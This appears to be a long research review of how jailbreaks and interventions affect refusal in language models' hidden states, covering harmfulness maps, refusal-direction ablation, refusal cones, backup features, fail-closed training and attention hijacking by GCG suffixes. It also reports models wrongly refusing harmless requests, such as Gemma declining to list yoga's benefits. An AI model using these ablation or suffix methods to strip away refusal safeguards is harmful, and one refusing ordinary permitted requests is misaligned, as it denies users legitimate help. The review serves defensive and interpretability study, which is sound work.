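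Lin and colleagues also tried to undo the jailbreaks by having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase 100 attacked prompts before passing them to Llama 2 7B. This cut the successes of the direction-aimed GCG from 75 to 5. Among the prompts that stopped working, the difference before and after paraphrasing accounted for 54% of the variation on the map and 12% of the variation in the remaining components. They conclude that paraphrasing mainly changes harmfulness. The corresponding AutoDAN prompts show the reverse, with 4% on the map and 13% in the remaining components, but there were only about a dozen of them. These figures also measure only how much the prompts moved, so they don't show that the prompts returned to the harmful side.

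### Is Gemma 7B an exception?

On Gemma 7B, successful PAIR prompts are slightly further from the harmless centre than failed ones, and so are successful GCG prompts when GCG runs without early stopping. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that Gemma 7B is "not explicitly aligned" and cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The source they cite for the first claim doesn't support it. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, and lists safety among the aims of the fine-tuned models. In its human evaluation on about 400 safety prompts, version 1.1 of the 7B chat model had a win rate of 63.5% against Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct. Arditi and colleagues list Gemma 7B among the models aligned by preference optimisation, and find a direction in its hidden states that controls refusal.

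The second claim is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' own tests, in which Gemma 7B answered only 4.81% of the 520 plain AdvBench requests. A model that refuses or deflects nearly all of these requests but normally answers harmless instructions must distinguish between the two somehow.

Their evidence for the claim is that only 7.96% of the variance in Gemma's hidden states lies between the harmful and harmless questions. This figure covers the whole hidden state, whereas the 85.57% for Llama 2 7B covers only the two components of the map. Over the whole hidden state, Llama's figure is at least 43%. That is still much higher than Gemma's, but two groups can be separate even when little of the variance lies between them. Gemma 7B's hidden states have 3,072 coordinates, and most of the remaining 92% of the variance could come from topic and wording, in directions unrelated to harm.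 PCA would then favour those directions.

The choice of layer could also explain the disagreement. Lin and colleagues used the top layer, while Arditi and colleagues took their direction at layer 14 of 28, at the template-end position. A signal that is clear halfway through the model may be less prominent in the top layer, where the hidden state is used to predict the next token.

Studies of other models give this explanation some support:

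- *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) places its probes about two thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, where it reports that a linear probe can best separate malicious from harmless inputs.
- *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) tested probes on harmful requests from a different collection than the one used for training, and their accuracy peaked in the lower-to-middle layers.
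- *NeuroBreak* (2025) found that probe accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones, which gives less reason to distrust a late layer.

None of these results concerns Gemma 7B. The direct test would be redrawing Lin and colleagues' map at layer 14 with the same 200 questions. If the groups separated there and successful PAIR prompts moved further than failed ones, the exception would come from how the shift was measured. If the groups separated but the PAIR reversal remained, Gemma would be a real counterexample, though a weak one, since the reversal is only about 2 points.

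Vicuna 7B is a more serious problem for the general claim. Its plain AdvBench requests already sit at 58%, past the midpoint towards the harmless centre, yet it answered only 3.85% of them. Successful GCG prompts sit at 8%, near the harmful centre, so on average they moved away from the harmless one. Position on the map therefore did not determine whether Vicuna answered or refused. The prompts' format may partly explain these positions, because the AdvBench requests are commands and the map was built from questions.

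### Do jailbreaks leave a "safety boundary" instead?

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, based on a much larger sample. They argue that the model recognises harmful requests within a closed region of hidden-state space, and that jailbreaks work by moving requests out of that region. A request could leave in any direction, so it would not need to move towards the harmless prompts. This would be consistent with the Vicuna result, and Gao and colleagues made their maps using an earlier version of the same model, Vicuna 7B v1.3.

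The researchers used 32,507 prompts, made up of 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven attacks. Almost half of the jailbreak prompts come from one attack, and only 110 come from PAIR. The researchers recorded the last token's hidden state at each of the 32 layers and reduced it to two dimensions with multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve the distances between points.

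On these maps, harmful and harmless prompts overlap in most layers, and the jailbreak prompts form separate groups. In the low layers, the jailbreaks scatter widely outside the harmful region. In the middle layers they lie closer to the harmless prompts, and in the deep layers they cluster and partly overlap the harmful region. Gao and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks take effect early and that no straight line separates harmful from harmless prompts in most layers. The maps can't establish the second conclusion, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the full 4,096-dimensional space.

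To measure the region without a map, they draw a ball around the harmful prompts' centre $c$, with a radius $r$ just large enough to contain 80% of them. The inclusion ratio is the share of $n$ jailbreak prompts whose hidden states $h_i$ fall inside the ball:

$$\rho = \frac{\left|\{\,i : \lVert h_i - c \rVert \le r\,\}\right|}{n}$$

The ratio stays below 0.4 for the jailbreaks, while for the harmful requests it is 0.8 by construction, so most jailbreak prompts lie unusually far from the centre of the harmful ones. But the jailbreaks' wording alone could have moved them there, and Gao and colleagues had no control set of harmless prompts with the same wording.

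#### Does sample size explain the disagreement?

Gao and colleagues attribute contradictory earlier findings to small samples, of about 100 prompts or fewer per type. They repeated the *JailbreakLens* analysis at the lowest layer, where most jailbreaks had fallen on the harmless side with 100 prompts of each type. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, about half of the jailbreaks fell on the harmful side. They also repeated a layer 27 analysis from EEG-Defender, a 2024 defence. With 60 prompts of each type, the jailbreaks lay close to the harmless prompts, but with 500 they lay apart from both groups.

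These reruns are a good reason to distrust small maps, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If the harmful and harmless prompts come from collections with different topics or formats, adding more prompts won't remove that difference. Lin and colleagues used only 200 reference questions but matched them closely, whereas Gao and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a general instruction set and their harmful ones from several specialised collections.

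The choice of prompt collection also has large effects in other work. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracked entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in the intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It found that entropy separated harmful prompts from routine requests, but less well when the harmless prompts also dealt with sensitive subjects.

This matters most for the claim about low layers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also finds that jailbreak and harmless prompts become separable early in the model, and suggests that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after reading the input. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an early-layer probe that largely detected topic rather than harm. The probe had an AUROC of 0.643 for separating harmful from harmless prompts, but 0.866 for separating two collections of harmless prompts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly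 chosen prompt from one group scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is chance. A middle-layer probe scored 0.933 and 0.792 on the same two tasks. An early shift on Gao and colleagues' maps could have a similar cause.

#### What happens when researchers move the hidden state?

Gao and colleagues also pushed the hidden states of harmful requests in random directions. Without a push, the model refused over 99% of the requests. Refusals fell as the push grew and dropped sharply at a particular distance, which the researchers treat as an estimate of the safe region's boundary. This distance was between 10 and 20 units at the lowest layer and larger in deeper layers. The researchers infer that the safe region is smallest early in the model and that jailbreaks can escape it most easily there.

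A simpler explanation is that large random pushes damage the model. Gao and colleagues detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they count gibberish as a successful attack. For one request, the model refused after a push of 5 units, answered at 30, refused again in broken English at 80 and started writing a slide presentation at 100. A single boundary crossing doesn't seem to explain this switching back and forth. Hidden states also tend to grow longer as successive blocks add to them, so deeper layers may need larger pushes simply because the same distance is a smaller relative change there.

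Their defence is a more targeted test. It pulls extreme coordinates of the hidden state back towards the average for harmful requests, in layers chosen by an automated search. The search mostly chose low and middle layers, which the researchers take as confirmation that these matter most. But it started with layers 2 and 12 already selected and favoured solutions with few layers, and on Llama 2 7B it ended with those two.

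The defence raised Llama 2 7B's average refusal rate across four attacks from 73.5% to 98%, and Vicuna 7B's from 12.5% to 69.5%. It also moved every jailbreak prompt in the mapping experiment inside the ball around the harmful requests. But Vicuna refused only 44% of the AutoDAN prompts, so returning a jailbreak to the harmful region was often not enough to make the model refuse.

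## Is refusal controlled by one direction in the hidden state?

Removing one direction from a chat model's hidden states is often enough to stop it refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues showed this in 2024 on 13 open models and concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Later studies found other directions that also control refusal, and differences between kinds of refusal that one direction doesn't capture. Most of these findings are compatible, because removing one direction can stop refusal even if refusal involves more than that direction.

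### Removing the direction and adding it

The 13 models belong to the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed candidate vectors by subtracting the mean hidden state on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the vector that best turned refusal on and off. Because they chose the vector by its effect on those instructions, the real evidence is its effect on new prompts.

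In the first test, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection. They ablated (removed) the direction at every layer and token position, so that no part of the model could use it. The models refused nearly all of these instructions without the intervention and far fewer with it.

The second test added the vector while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. It was added at every token position, but only in the layer it came from. The models refused many requests that they would normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

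Ablation hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics for the largest model in each family. But scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes the difference in mean hidden states between refused and non-refused prompts in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tests this direction with the same two interventions.

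### What do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here?

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because the model stops refusing harmful requests when it can't use the direction, and adding the direction makes it refuse even harmless ones. These findings don't imply that it is the only direction with these properties.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model's hidden states have two coordinates, and it refuses whenever they add up to more than 8. A harmful request sits at (6, 5), with a sum of 11, so the model refuses. Removing the first coordinate leaves a sum of 5 and removing the second leaves 6, so the model answers either way. A harmless request sits at (0, 0), and adding 9 to either coordinate makes the model refuse it. Each coordinate therefore passes both the necessity test and the sufficiency test, even though the two are perpendicular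 and the model uses both.

The original results also include an exception to the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested an equivalent form of the ablation on 159 harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt (the developer's instructions placed before the user's message). Qwen 72B answered 78.0% of the requests with its system prompt and 79.2% without. Llama 2 70B answered only 4.4% with its system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 62.9% without. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the guidelines doesn't fully explain the difference between the Qwen and Llama 2 families. With the system prompt in place, something other than the ablated direction kept Llama 2 from giving harmful answers to most of the requests.

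The researchers describe their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They also say that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the vector does, and that the vector might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Gemma's yoga reply fits the first possibility, since it gave a made-up danger as the reason for refusing. Zhao and colleagues later found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction.

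### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by training them instead of averaging hidden states. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

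On seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the trained directions were about as good as the difference in means at switching refusal off by ablation, and better on average at inducing it. They also did less damage. On Gemma 2 2B, ablation lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8 with the difference in means, but only to 51.4 with the trained direction. The difference in means therefore seems to contain something not needed to control refusal.

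They then looked for whole regions of directions with the two properties. The regions are cones, which they define by a set of perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \ldots, b_N$:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The cone contains every nonzero combination of the vectors whose weights are all zero or positive. In two dimensions it is a quarter of the plane, and in three it looks like the corner of a room. The definition excludes negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal.

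Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, checking each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in the smaller Qwen models. So the claim that every direction in a cone controls refusal is only approximately true of the larger cones. The researchers suggest that bigger models support more dimensions because their hidden states are longer, with 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

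A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. In the made-up example, every direction between the two coordinate axes also passes both tests. Ablating the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), moves the harmful request from (6, 5) to (0.5, −0.5), which has a sum of 0. Adding 9 units of the same direction to the harmless request gives a sum of 12.7. The example therefore has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, even though the model's decision depends on a single number.

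Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether directions from the same cone have different effects. For each harmful prompt, they sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the one that worked best. With few samples, this produced more successful attacks than ablating the same direction each time and sampling the replies at random. With many samples, the randomness in the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

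### Why can perpendicular directions still depend on each other?

Removing one direction from a hidden state leaves the component along any perpendicular direction unchanged in that state, but it can change that component in later layers, because later blocks compute their outputs from the altered state. If a block normally reads direction $v$ and writes along a perpendicular direction $u$, then ablating $v$ in an early layer will weaken the component along $u$ in later layers.

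Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, then ran 128 harmful instructions through the model while ablating one direction or the other. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore defined a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ meet it if ablating one doesn't change the hidden states' cosine similarity with the other at any of the layers considered:

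$$\cos\big(h^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{without } v}, u\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(h^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{without } u}, v\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $h^{(l)}_{\text{without } v}$ is the hidden state at the same layer when the researchers ablate $v$ throughout.

They found several refusal directions that nearly satisfied this condition, relative to both the difference in means and each other. Ablating one of these directions worked clearly better than ablating a random one, but the directions they found later were weaker. Even the first only partly controlled refusal, since ablating it gave an attack success rate of roughly 36%. Adding machine-optimised suffixes aimed at this direction to prompts also weakened it, and succeeded about as often as ablation.

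Ablating the independent directions together was more effective than ablating one alone. On Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each direction added, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

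The evidence shows that several signals contribute separately to refusal, but independent signals can feed into one total, so it doesn't show that the model makes several separate decisions. In the made-up example, a more flagrant request might sit at (9, 9). The model would still refuse it if either coordinate were removed, but would answer if both were, so removing more coordinates would defeat more refusals. The researchers also trained all their directions on the same target replies, which they generated using the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

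### Do different kinds of refusal have different directions?

Chat models also decline requests that aren't harmful, sometimes because they lack the ability to do what the user asks, or because the request is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refused requests on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. Six categories concern safety or content policy, two concern missing abilities, two concern unclear requests, and one consists of harmless requests that the models wrongly refuse.

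On Gemma, most pairs of these directions have a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs are nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories are more similar to one another than to the rest. Joad and colleagues emphasise the differences, but the similarities are also large, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would almost always have a cosine close to 0. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because ten of the 11 directions are computed using the average for the same pool of harmless prompts.

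The 2026 study *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* looks for a direction shared by refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. It tests six models on 213 matched sets of prompts, with control prompts for each kind of refusal. The hidden states of the control pairs were more similar than those of the refusal pairs at every layer, so shared wording is unlikely to explain any common refusal direction.

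#### Adding different directions has similar effects

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each of the 11 directions on 200 prompts, half of which it should refuse and half of which were harmless. They had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. On Gemma, steering along any of the directions raised refusal to 92–100% on the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% on the harmless ones. The researchers describe the directions as a shared control knob.

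In the tables, Qwen's direction for incomplete requests is an exception. Steering along it left refusal at 50% on the first group and 47% on the second, so the push had almost no net effect at the reported strength. The high rates for the other directions make them look more alike than they may be, because two directions of different strength will both reach 100% if the push is large enough. Joad and colleagues tested weaker pushes and found that refusal approached the maximum somewhat more gradually for the categories unrelated to safety.

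The directions changed the style of refusal more than its frequency. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it was an AI. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several of the safety directions produced refusals that discussed illegality or harm.

#### Removing them does not

The researchers also ablated each direction and counted how many requests the model stopped refusing. For this test they pooled requests from different categories. The mixed direction in the last row comes from prompts sampled across all 11 categories.

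| Direction removed | Qwen 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Directions from single categories transfer poorly, but one mixed direction removes most refusals on all three models. The figures for the general safety direction are surprisingly low, since the paper also reports that ablating a safety direction sharply reduces refusals in the safety categories.

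A simple model could explain why adding the directions works so much better than removing them. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a part common to all categories and a part of its own, and that all these parts are perpendicular and equally long. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, which is typical of the measured values. Adding any direction also adds the common part, so they all produce refusal. But if a hidden state lies along one category's direction, ablating a different category's direction leaves half of the common part, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Ablating the average of all 11 directions removes the common part completely.

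Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to find more direct evidence that different categories of refusal have a part in common. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features, chosen from many thousands, each with its own direction. In Gemma and Llama, a small set of features was active across many refusal categories, and a larger set was specific to one or a few. Steering with ten refusal features from any category increased refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, while random features had much weaker and less regular effects.

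Wrongful refusals of harmless requests may need more than one direction to describe. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that explaining 80% of the variance in the hidden states takes substantially more principal components for these refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. This could mean that a single direction misses much of the signal, or that the harmless requests covered more varied topics, since the variance includes everything that differs between the prompts.

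### Features that become active when others are removed

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the features that refusal depends on in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with features whose directions were close to the refusal direction and narrowed these to sets whose removal made the model comply. Across 861 harmful prompts, they found 2,538 such features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Removing them produced harmful answers to 33% of the prompts on Gemma and 70% on Llama. Removing the same number of random active features produced five harmful answers on Gemma and none on Llama.

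Many of the important features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Removing them still had an effect, even though they were already at zero. When Prakash and colleagues left them out of the ablation, the number of successful attacks fell from roughly 280 to 103 on Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 on Llama. They infer that the inactive features become active when the others are removed and help restore the refusal. Researchers call this kind of self-repair the hydra effect.

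The features' role is harder to interpret because of where they become active. In Llama, 74% of them became active on the fixed tokens around the user's message, nearly always on the first token of the conversation. Information only flows forwards through the prompt, so the hidden state at the first token can't contain anything about the request. A feature that becomes active there must be a reaction to the ablation rather than a second detector of harm.

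Feature activity on the first token could still affect refusal, because the model can use that token's hidden state when it processes later tokens. Prakash and colleagues tested this by forcing the features to be active on the first token while the models answered harmless questions. Gemma's output described meditation as potentially harmful. When the researchers activated the features more strongly, its output described meditation as illegal and it refused to answer. Llama produced only broken sentences containing the word "no". The evidence for backup refusal features is therefore stronger in Gemma than in Llama. The features also depend on the autoencoder, because earlier work found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features.

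### Can training make refusal depend on several directions?

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that the extra directions don't protect ordinary models. On the four models they tested, ablating only the difference-in-means direction sharply raised the attack success rate. They call such refusal "fail-open" because the model complies when one part of the mechanism is lost.

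Their training method tries to give the model backup ways to refuse. It finds a refusal direction in the model, blocks that direction, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this for ten rounds, each time finding another direction and blocking it along with the earlier ones. Throughout, the training keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to its original replies.

After this training, Llama 3 8B kept refusing when the researchers ablated all ten directions together. The attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, each training round blocked only the newest direction. Ablating that model's ten directions together raised the attack success rate to 97%, even though several of them could induce refusal when added. A model can therefore have several directions that each induce refusal and still fail to refuse when all of them are ablated.

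The 1% result needs careful reading because the final round trains the model to refuse under exactly this ablation. If the model still refuses with all ten directions removed, something outside them must be producing those refusals. The last five directions were also nearly inactive on ordinary harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced refusal mechanisms that a search for directions can't detect.

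They also measured how jailbreaks affect the first five directions. Machine-optimised suffixes weakened all five by 10–15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. The researchers say that no attack suppressed all the directions at once, which is true only if "suppressed" means "eliminated", because the attacks weakened all five active directions.

Training models to have backup refusal directions reduced the average attack success rate from about 28% to 1.6% across five models and six attacks, though one attack that scrambles word order still worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. A different defence, which trains models against disturbances of their hidden states without building in backup directions, reached 2.1%. The difference between the two defences was not statistically significant, so low attack success rates don't prove that redundancy protects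 the model. Stronger evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, where blocking all previous directions instead of only the latest one made attacks succeed about a fifth as often.

### Can a single direction predict or restore refusal?

A direction that switches refusal off may still be a poor predictor of which prompts the model will refuse. Kwon (2026) examined this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* using prefill attacks, which leave the prompt unchanged and force the model's reply to begin with a compliant phrase. The study is a single-author preprint from July 2026 and mostly covers models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

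A strong prefill made Qwen2.5-1.5B answer almost everything, so Kwon used a weaker one. The model then refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29. The direction between the two groups' mean hidden states separated them with an AUROC of 0.65, and the best such direction across layers and early reply positions reached 0.73. A linear probe trained on the whole hidden state reached about 0.85. Across four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probe's advantage was between 0.06 and 0.12. It had no advantage on SmolLM2, which is from another model family.

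Kwon concludes that the decision to refuse is spread over several directions. But a linear probe also uses only one direction, that of its weights. Its higher score shows that this direction predicts refusal better than the difference in means does, but not that prediction requires more than one direction. The size of the advantage is also uncertain with only 70 prompts. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.33.

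The steering results raise a similar question. Adding the difference between refused and answered prompts restored no refusals under the strong prefill, at any strength tried. Two other vectors did better:

- A harm direction added throughout the reply, at one fixed layer and strength, restored refusal on 48% of harmful prompts, compared with 14% for random directions of the same length.
- When Kwon added the harm direction at every token position, including the prompt, refusal of harmful prompts rose to 58%, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones.
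- A third vector, the average difference between the hidden states of normal refusals and of attacked replies, restored refusal on 74% of new harmful prompts when Kwon added it over the first half of the reply. Random vectors of the same length restored none.

The third vector, as described, is one average vector that Kwon computed on 260 prompts and added to the model's hidden states on 100 others. Its success therefore suggests that one vector can restore refusal in most cases if researchers choose it well and add it in the right place. Kwon, however, says the vector worked because it captures the model's full refusal state instead of a single direction. The direction that failed came from only 70 prompts and barely predicted refusal, so its failure is weak evidence about other directions.

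### Which of these claims conflict?

Later work supports Arditi and colleagues' main experimental result. Two papers, one by Wollschläger and colleagues and one by Coalson and Hong, confirm that ablating the difference in means disables refusal in ordinary models. The mixed direction that Joad and colleagues computed has a similar effect across many kinds of refusal. The existence of other directions is consistent with these results, because the tests show that one direction works without ruling out others.

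The backup features are also consistent with the single-direction result. Prakash and colleagues remove particular features, so other features can still write along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues remove the direction at every layer, which also erases whatever the backup features write along it. Backup features could therefore preserve refusal after the first intervention but not after the second.

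Several findings conflict with the stronger claim that refusal occupies only one dimension. If everything that contributes to refusal lay in one dimension, Wollschläger and colleagues shouldn't have found directions that affect refusal while leaving the difference in means nearly unchanged. The Llama 2 results with system prompts and the differences between Joad and colleagues' categories also count against the claim. A weaker version remains possible, in which several signals feed into one final quantity that determines whether the model refuses.

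To test the weaker version, researchers could ablate the difference in means throughout the model and then add one of the independent directions. If the model started refusing again, that direction could cause refusal without relying on the difference in means. If it didn't, the two signals probably converge before the reply begins.

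## How do jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal?

A jailbreak prompt can weaken the refusal signal (the component of the hidden state along the refusal direction) without anyone editing the hidden states. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a machine-optimised suffix lowered this signal in one small model to about the level of harmless requests. The parts of the network that normally produce the signal were attending to the suffix instead of the request. A later study found that jailbreaks also weakened the signal in three larger models, and that restoring it largely stopped the jailbreaks. There is less evidence about what lowers the signal.

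### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B Chat and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and the refusal direction. The similarity was very high, and it stayed high when they added a random suffix to the requests. When they instead added a suffix optimised to jailbreak the model, the similarity fell close to the level for 128 harmless requests that the model answered.

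They then looked for the components behind the fall. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token that the model is processing, a head gives a weight $A_i$ to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each weight by a vector $v_i$ computed from that token's hidden state, and adds the total to the current hidden state. The head's contribution to the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is therefore

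$$c = \Big(\sum_i A_i v_i\Big) \cdot \hat{r} = \sum_i A_i \,(v_i \cdot \hat{r})$$

Suppose each token of a harmful request supplies 10 units along the refusal direction and all other tokens supply none. A head with 80% of its attention on the request contributes 8 units. If a suffix reduces that share to 20%, the head contributes 2 units, even though each of the request's tokens still supplies 10.

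Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on plain harmful requests. With the optimised suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Heads chosen for their high contributions in one condition will tend to contribute somewhat less in any other, but the random suffix controls for that. The contributions are projections onto the refusal direction, so unlike the cosine, they can't fall just because the hidden state grows in other directions.

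The researchers say their analysis covers only one model and one suffix and doesn't fully explain how suffixes work. The analysis is also purely observational, since they didn't move the attention back to the request to see whether the refusal signal returned.

### Blocking the suffix's path

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix placed after the request can't change the hidden states of the request's tokens. It can affect the reply only through the closing template tokens and the reply itself, which come after the suffix.

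In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested which of these routes matters in Gemma 2 2B. They generated 1,200 suffixes with GCG, the suffix-search method that Lin and colleagues also used, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. They sampled 1,000 successful jailbreaks from the results and, in every layer, stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix.

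The model refused almost every time when the researchers blocked the route to the template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked the route to the reply tokens. Blocking the template route still defeated most of the jailbreaks for most suffixes when the researchers forced the reply to begin with a willing phrase. This suggests that the suffix does more than get the model to start a willing reply, which it then continues.

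They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt. In most cases the model then answered the harmful request. Also copying the output at the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate slightly.

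These experiments show that the suffix's effect on the template tokens is necessary for most of these jailbreaks and usually enough to produce one. The suffix may work by drawing attention away from the request, by supplying something of its own that pushes the model towards answering, or both. Blocking attention to the suffix removes whatever it supplies and also frees attention for the request, since the attention weights must add up to 1. Neither this study nor the Qwen experiment kept the heads' attention on the request while leaving the suffix visible, which would separate the two effects.

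Ben-Tov and colleagues did measure how much each part of the prompt contributes. If $y$ is the attention block's whole output at the template-end position and $y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the group's share is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. In one example, where a GCG suffix followed a harmful instruction, the instruction's share faded after layer 7 and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Across 30 harmful instructions, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten jailbreak that demands that the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. Suffixes with larger shares also tended to work on more instructions.

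The handwritten jailbreak contributes a smaller share of the attention output at the template tokens than the GCG suffix does, but it can still get a model to answer, so this account may not apply to every jailbreak. The share is also measured over the whole attention output, so a large share for the suffix doesn't show how much the refusal signal fell.

### Four attacks on three models

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether other jailbreaks move the hidden state against the refusal direction. The researchers applied four attacks to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of handwritten jailbreaks.

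For each attack and layer, they averaged the shift over the prompts that succeeded. They then computed the cosine between this average and the reverse of the refusal direction at the same layer:

$$\cos\big(\bar{\Delta}^{(l)},\, -r^{(l)}\big)$$

The baseline replaced the refusal direction with the difference between two random halves of the mixed harmful and harmless prompts. All four attacks scored significantly above this baseline on average, and the alignment appeared at every layer except the earliest.

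The paper plots the cosines by layer but doesn't list their values, and even a small cosine can be above chance. Llama 3 8B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above that, yet only 9% of the shift's squared length would lie along the refusal direction. The comparison therefore shows that successful jailbreaks tend to move hidden states against the refusal direction, but not that this movement makes up most of the shift.

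It also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show that successful jailbreaks weaken the signal more than failed ones do. The refusal direction comes from 500 AdvBench requests and 500 general instructions, which aren't closely matched.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) reports the same kind of fall. It computes a refusal direction by Arditi and colleagues' method and finds that the last token's cosine similarity with that direction drops markedly on jailbreak prompts. The discussion of this result gives no figures and doesn't name the model or the attacks, so the result is a weak replication and adds little about how widely the earlier finding holds.

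### Does restoring the signal stop the jailbreak?

Yu and colleagues also intervened. They gave the three models the jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and reset the hidden states' component along the refusal direction to its average on the original requests:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} + \bar{c}\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average projection of the plain harmful requests at that layer. The intervention leaves the jailbreak's other changes to the hidden state in place. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks, and the researchers conclude that the intervention effectively disables the attacks.

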